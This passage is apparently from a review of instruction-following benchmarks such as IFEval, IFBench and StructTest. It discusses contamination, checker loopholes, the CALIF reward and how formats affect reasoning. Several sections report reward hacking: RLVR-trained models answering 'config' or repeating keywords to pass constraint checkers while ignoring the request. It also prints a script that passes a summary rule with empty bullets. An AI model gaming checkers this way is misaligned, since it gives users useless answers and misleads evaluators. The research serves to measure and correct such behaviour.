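Most of GPT-5's drop comes from the scoring, which requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a group, so the drop is weaker evidence of overfitting to the original prompts than it appears. A model that had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures tended to fall in the same groups.

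The results for pairs of prompts better show the effect of a single change. GPT-5 passed both prompts in a pair at least 93.0% of the time for each kind of variant. It must have passed each prompt in those pairs at least that often, so changing a prompt lowered its pass rate by no more than about three points. Some of that drop may be due to extra difficulty, since "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400". So GPT-5 hadn't simply memorised IFEval's prompts, though it may still have practised the 25 constraint types.

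Reliable@10 is useful to someone who needs a model to work however users phrase their requests. It also changes the rankings. Gemma-3-27B was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

In a pilot study, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts and varied only the word limit, using 76 values from 50 to 800. When the limit rose from "at most 600" to "at most 610", Qwen3-8B failed many prompts it had passed. Every answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so these failures must come from the model's sensitivity to its prompt.

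Models can be trained to score well on IFEval++ as easily as on IFEval. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing exact matches with the test. Its reliable@10 score rose above 45% within about 200 steps, while training on general instructions lowered the score slightly.

### Is practice contamination?

Dong and colleagues present that result as a way to make models more reliable. Much of the same training data might count as near-duplicates of test items, and therefore as contamination, by the standard Spiesberger and colleagues used for other benchmarks.

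Researchers have a similar disagreement about generated puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues, who built BeyondBench, regard improvement from training on its generators as genuine learning. They have a good argument, because a model can't solve a new puzzle by recalling an old answer, and people also learn by practice. Spiesberger and colleagues regard such gains as shallow if they don't extend to other tests.

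Both descriptions can be true of the same model. To test how far the gains extend, Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. They trained another on documents from the generator used for their own LIFT-Bench, with the benchmark's scoring formula as the reward. The table shows the change in score, in points.

| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT's generator |
|---|---|---|
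| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

People wrote the prompts for AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, and neither benchmark closely resembles either set of training data. The copy trained on LIFT's generator almost doubled its LIFT-Bench score, from 42.3% to 82.2%, but barely improved on anything else. Changes of about a point on the other benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

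*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five model set-ups. RLVR on constraints raised their average IFBench score from 26.98% to 44.93%. But on three benchmarks that grade a broader range of requirements, the trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

Training can produce broader gains. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports on a model trained on single requests with constraints written by experts. Its score rose by 8.2 points on ComplexConstraints, the benchmark most like the training, 7.7 on AdvancedIF and 4.5 on IFBench. It also rose by 8.3 points on MultiChallenge, which consists of conversations with several turns, although the training included no such conversations. The variety of the tasks may explain the broader gains,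 but this model was also much larger than Qwen2.5-7B and started from a different level, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the cause.

Srivastava and colleagues are right, then, that practice teaches a model something real. In most of these experiments, though, what it learned was narrow.

Comparing models is also hard, because some are trained more than others to follow rules like these. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beats Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, by 82.9% to 70.2% on IFBench but loses to it by 45.3% to 60.0% on MultiChallenge. Someone choosing between them by IFBench alone might pick the wrong one for a chatbot. Even if every point on IFBench reflects real skill, one developer may have put much more effort into that skill than the other.

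### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to test constraint types that no developer has trained on. IFBench did this at first with its 58 types, but their checkers are now public, so anyone can use them as training rewards. To keep the advantage, a benchmark has to keep some types private, though these have the same weaknesses as other private tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved in this direction in September, when it doubled the weight of private test material in its overall index to 40%, explicitly to prevent developers from gaming the results.

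Holding types back also lets an evaluator measure practice, as comparing public and private seeds does. The evaluator could write 60 new types, publish 30 chosen at random, and keep the rest private. This avoids the main problem in comparing IFEval with IFBench. However, constraint types vary a lot in difficulty. If pass rates had a standard deviation of 25 points between types, 30 types in each half would reliably reveal only gaps of about 18 points or more. Adding more prompts of the same types wouldn't help much. It would help to also test an older model that can't have practised the new types, and compare how much the newer model improves on it in each half.

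Another option is to replace the rules regularly. Each new type of rule needs a new checker, which introduces its own errors, and people have to confirm that the rule makes sense with each request. Scores from before and after a change aren't comparable unless the evaluator retests the old models. New types also tend to resemble old ones, so a model that has practised counting words, sentences and keywords will have an advantage when the new rule counts paragraphs.

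Using a wide range of numbers takes much less work, because the evaluator only has to change a parameter. It exposes a model that has practised a narrow range, as Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment showed. This defence is limited, though, because training on a wider range removed the disadvantage in the same experiment, and any developer can do that. An evaluator can still check for practice by running one template across many values, as in Dong and colleagues' pilot. If the pass rate peaks at the values in the public benchmark and is lower on both sides, practice is the likely reason.

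Developers could also disclose what they trained on. A useful disclosure would include the constraint types and number ranges in the training data, whether the benchmark's own checkers supplied the reward, and definitions of terms such as "held-out". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports a gain of 24.7% on "held-out" IFBench after training with Python checkers and model judges. The term can mean that only the test prompts were new to the model or that the constraint types were new as well, which is a much stronger claim. Outsiders can check a disclosure only if the developer publishes the training data, which most leading companies don't.

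## What an answer can lack and still pass

A program can get full marks on some rule-based tests without attempting the task. In one part of StructTest, the prompt contains an article and asks for a summary in a set number of bullet points, each starting with a given symbol. The rule that Chen and colleagues published counts the symbols, so this short script passes every time:

```python
import re

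def summarise(prompt):
    n, symbol = re.search(
        r"in (\d+) bullet points using the following symbol: (\S)", prompt
    ).groups()
    return "<summary>\n" + (symbol + "\n") * int(n) + "</summary>"
```

A script can pass the bullet-point items while ignoring the article, by printing five empty bullet points when the prompt asks for five. It would score higher on these items than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed 99.83%, and DeepSeek-R1, which passed 94.50%, even though it summarises nothing. With a few more lines, it could also handle the sentence-count task, for example by printing "Yes." five times.

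Chen and colleagues plan to tighten a rule whenever someone finds a loophole like this. Requiring at least ten words in every bullet would stop the script, but a new version could pass by copying the article's opening sentences.

Some StructTest tasks don't have this weakness. An ordinary program can also rename the variables in code or write the nested HTML tags, but doing so completes everything the prompt asked for. In the summary tasks, the rule tests only the constraint.

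Chen and colleagues cite the null model, which fooled model judges with one fixed reply, as a reason to distrust such judges. The empty bullets also get a top score for a useless answer, but the failure is different. The judges misjudged quality, which they were supposed to assess, whereas the checker correctly counts five bullets, and the error lies in treating its verdict as a measure of summarising. A fixed reply would not often pass the rule, because the required number of bullets changes from prompt to prompt. But a script that gets past the rule takes a few minutes to write, while fooling the judges took a carefully designed text and an automated search.

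### Six things a rule can miss

The table gives one example for each of six qualities that a rule can miss. The relevance and completeness examples are real answers from Yoon and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi describe the reasoning example. The other three are invented.

| Missing quality | Prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Summarise a news story in five sentences | Five sentences with the wrong date for the main event |
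| Relevance | Explain a Python function, using no word more than five times | "config" |
| Completeness | Define four musical terms in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullets | The four terms, without definitions |
| Sound reasoning | Find the rule that separates two groups of examples | The group of each example, with no general rule |
| Tone | Summarise a complaint for the refunds team in four bullet points | Four bullets that mock the customer |
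| Harmlessness | Advise a patient who missed a dose of a blood thinner, in three sentences | Three sentences that recommend a double dose |

In the reasoning case, the checker tested only whether the model put each example in the right group. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with this checker listed the groups instead of finding the rule.

Extra rules can catch some of these faults. A program could test the model's stated rule on new examples, where a rule that only lists the old ones would fail. It could also require every number in a summary to appear in the article, which would catch an invented date but not a date from the article attached to the wrong event. No simple program can recognise mockery or dangerous medical advice in general.

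### How often real models do this

Yoon and colleagues measured both constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. They used the benchmark's own checkers to measure constraint satisfaction. For quality, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated how well an answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

Among leading models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse responses. In a follow-up comparison, every model got high ratings when it received the request alone, so the difference wasn't due to some models being worse at the requests themselves. Adding the constraint lowered the ratings, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

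DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed this answer, but the judges scored it 2.00.

Training on checkers makes the problem worse. The researchers trained five model set-ups with RLVR, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. They also tested their corrected reward, CALIF. The table shows the averages, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge.

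| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| After RLVR on constraints | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| After training with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

The one-word answer "config" came from a model trained with RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen similar behaviour a year earlier. One of their trained models was given a problem about a flower shop's profits and a list of required keywords. It repeated the keywords over and over and never attempted the calculation.

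### How CALIF changes the reward

CALIF starts from a formula for the probability of an answer y, given a request x and constraints c. By Bayes' rule,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which a checker tests. The second measures how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone, which ordinary RLVR leaves out. "config" scores high on the first term but low on the second.

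The original model, before training, can estimate the missing term. Given the request without the constraints, it assigns a probability to each token of the answer. The average log-probability per token, ℓ, is higher for answers that are more natural under the model.

Simply rewarding a high ℓ encourages repetition, because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

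CALIF therefore rewards only a middle range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The value of ℓ for the constrained answer, ℓ₀, sets the bottom of the range, and the value for the free answer, ℓ₁, sets the top. If r is the share of constraints that a new answer meets, then its reward is

| Value of ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r |
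| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1, provided r is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9, and three answers all meet the constraint. A one-word answer with ℓ = −6 scores 1, a proper explanation with ℓ = −1.2 scores 1.1, and a repeated phrase with ℓ = −0.6 scores 0. The bonus is small, but the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt with each other, so if they all pass and none has ℓ above ℓ₁, the bonus alone determines which ones the model learns to prefer.

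Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16, the same as with ordinary RLVR. Without the upper one, it fell to 3.51.

The correction lowers constraint scores. CALIF kept 7.66 of the 17.95 points that RLVR had added to constraint satisfaction, or about 43%. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar loss when they combined the checker with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training with both gave a score of 31.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.3 for rules alone, but only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6. Much of RLVR's gain in constraint scores may therefore come from answers that neglect the request.

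On the researchers' three broader benchmarks, models trained with CALIF beat their original versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 for ordinary RLVR.

### Objections to the quality scores

Quality ratings from model judges bring back biases that rules were meant to avoid. The judges' instructions mention depth and creativity, which favour longer answers, and RLVR cut the average answer from Qwen3-1.7B to 152 tokens. Judges can also be too lenient about factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 7 out of 10 to an explanation of relativistic speed that wrongly attributes the slowing of time to the formula for adding velocities, a separate result.

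Yoon and colleagues reduced one of these risks, position bias, by having the judge compare pairs of answers in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. This does not correct for a preference for longer answers. CALIF's answers beat those from ordinary RLVR with an adjusted win rate of 78.10%. Ratings by people would be better evidence, although the problem with "config" is clear without a judge.

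A second objection is that some constraints leave little room for a good answer. One IFBench constraint forbids all spaces and line breaks, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint. Yet under one type of constraint the model must output a given sentence and "ignore all other requests", and under another it must repeat the request without answering it. A model that obeys either of these deserves a pass, but its output will get a terrible rating as an answer to the request.

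These two types can't explain most of the decline, because together they make up only about 4% of the prompts. If obeying lowered the score by 8 points each time, the average would fall by about 0.3 points, but it fell by 1.55 after RLVR.

Comparing answers to the same prompts gives the best evidence that the loss was avoidable. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the Python function within the word limit and scored 7 out of 10. After RLVR it wrote "config", and after CALIF it again passed with a 7. On prompts where a model's answer passed both before and after RLVR, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. The constraint can't explain that drop, because the untrained model had already met it with a better answer.

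The comparison of leading models is weaker evidence because it doesn't control for how each was trained, and some models that satisfied many constraints may have lost points by obeying the strangest ones. An evaluator could allow for the effect of strange constraints by having people write the best passing answer they can for each prompt, then rating the models' answers against those. A cheaper option is to report the share of answers that both pass the checker and get an acceptable rating from a judge.

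### What StructTest's correlations show

A test can miss a lot in individual answers and still rank models correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that StructTest does, and propose it as a cheap proxy for general reasoning ability. This is a claim about construct validity, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as how well a benchmark captures the ability it is supposed to measure.

The StructTest paper's evidence is the correlation between StructTest and two established benchmarks across 14 models. The reported correlations are 92.5% with Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, and 96.3% with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These percentages are values of Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The other figures in the table are new calculations from the paper's scores.

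| Models | Correlation with Arena | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All 14, as published | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| All 14, recalculated | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| The eight above 60% on StructTest | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The high correlation with Arena comes mostly from the gap between strong and weak models. Six models scored between 14% and 38% on StructTest, eight scored between 60% and 74%, and none fell in between. The stronger group also averaged 178 points more on Arena. For a set of models like this, almost any test that GPT-4o passes and Mistral-7B fails would correlate highly with Arena.

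StructTest often ranked the stronger models differently from Arena's voters. GPT-4o, for example, scored ten percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on StructTest but 37 points lower on Arena.

Some of the fall from 0.91 to 0.28 is a statistical effect called restriction of range. When models are close together, the differences between them are smaller, but chance and quirks of the tests matter as much as before. If the relationship is equally strong at every level, the expected correlation in a narrower group is

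r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of StructTest scores in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation among all the models. Here u is 0.23, so a correlation of 0.91 should fall to about 0.44.

With only eight models, a correlation of 0.28 isn't clearly different from 0.44. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.82. It also depends on which of the paper's tables the scores come from. DeepSeek-R1 averages 72.15% in the table of correlations and 74.76% in the main results, and using the main results for all eight models gives 0.39. The data therefore gives very little evidence that StructTest agrees with voters about strong models, which are the ones people choosing a model usually want to compare. It doesn't prove that StructTest ranks them badly, either.

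The correlation with MMLU holds up much better, at 0.91 among the same eight models. But Chen and colleagues list MMLU among the benchmarks vulnerable to contamination. Close agreement with MMLU is a bad sign if contamination has distorted its ranking, and if it hasn't, MMLU still ranks models well and there is less need for a replacement.

The maths tasks also had the highest correlation of StructTest's four areas. Because they rely on GSM8K's answer key, they are the part of StructTest most like a conventional benchmark. A fairer test of whether rule-based scores work as a proxy would leave out the maths tasks and include many more strong models.

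### Why the maths scores fell

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.7% on standard GSM8K but 77.33% on StructTest's Easy maths tasks, which add a required answer style. Most other models also did much worse than on standard tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised data instead of learning to generalise, or may have overfitted to certain answer formats.

Memorised answers are unlikely to have caused the drop, because they would help equally with the same questions in StructTest. Memorisation could have inflated both scores, but detecting that requires new questions.

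Failure to follow the format explains the results better than poor maths does. If the required style didn't affect Gemini's maths, getting the style wrong on just 16% of its correct answers would have produced the lower score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.78% on the Hard tasks, which add a required layout for the working, but only 60.73% on the Easy ones. The extra requirements are unlikely to have improved its arithmetic, so the particular answer styles probably made the difference. GPT-4o's failed answers often contained the right number, which also suggests that the format was the problem.

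Chen and colleagues don't describe the set-up behind the 91.7%, so a different prompt may account for part of the gap. The format may also have made the model worse at maths.

### Whether format demands impair reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason less well when they have to answer in formats such as JSON. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed, scoring 89.33% in ordinary text and 89.21% with a fixed JSON layout. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.51% to 23.44%, but software couldn't read 60% of its JSON answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 75.99% to 49.25%, and unreadable answers can't explain its drop because it gave almost none.

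Some of the losses came from the order of the answer and the reasoning. On another task, which asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning when the software forced it to write JSON, so it didn't work through the problem first.

In a reply titled *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt points out that the prompts for text and JSON were different. One told the model to "use the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, the same Llama model scored 78% on GSM8K with a forced structure and 77% without. Kurt works for .txt, which sells software for producing structured output and benefits from this conclusion, but his criticism of the prompts is easy to verify, and the code is public.

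Later studies compared the conditions more carefully. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on easy and hard maths, with and without a detailed JSON layout.

| Model | GSM8K, free text | GSM8K, JSON | Hard maths, free text | Hard maths, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 92.0% | 56.2% | 44.0% |
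| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.0% | 62.3% | 34.3% |

The JSON format made no statistically significant difference on GSM8K, but on competition problems it lowered the scores of three of the four models by 12 to 36 points. The JSON prompt also asked for more explanation than the free-text one, so Fan wrote a third prompt that asked for the same explanation in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with that prompt, so most of its loss came from the JSON format.

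Haiku often ran out of space before finishing its answer. GPT-4o mini did badly even with four times the space, which suggests that writing valid JSON interfered with its reasoning. Letting the models reason in ordinary text before converting the result to JSON recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found a similar pattern across maths, science and logic. When the prompt asked for a format but no software enforced it, six open models lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points. Of four commercial models, the oldest lost 5.2 points and the others gained slightly. The researchers first graded the maths answers with a program, but switched to a model judge because the program missed correct answers inside the formatting, which made the loss look larger than it was.

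When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, its writing score from a model judge also fell, from 51.5% to 37.8%. Most of the loss remained when the researchers removed the LaTeX symbols before judging, so the text itself had become worse.

Researchers disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Software can enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to this blocking. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, requesting JSON lowered GSM8K scores little or not at all, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 to 25.3 points, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues used harder questions, which may explain the difference.

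A required format may slightly lower even very strong models' accuracy when the questions are hard enough. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems when it had to answer in JSON. That is a difference of seven answers in 133, so the experiment needs repeating.

StructTest requests a format but doesn't enforce it, and GSM8K's questions are easy for a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro. The later studies found small effects under those conditions, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed in the 2024 experiment. Impaired reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 14-point drop, and failure to follow the format remains the best explanation. For weaker models, the cause could be a mixture of the two.

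Test builders can avoid this uncertainty by recording two verdicts for each answer, one for the number and one for the format. The program that looks for the number has to find it even when the format is wrong, or it will still reject correct numbers because of their format. When Kurt regraded one set of saved answers to the last-letter task, a strict search pattern accepted 35% and a more flexible set of patterns accepted 61%.
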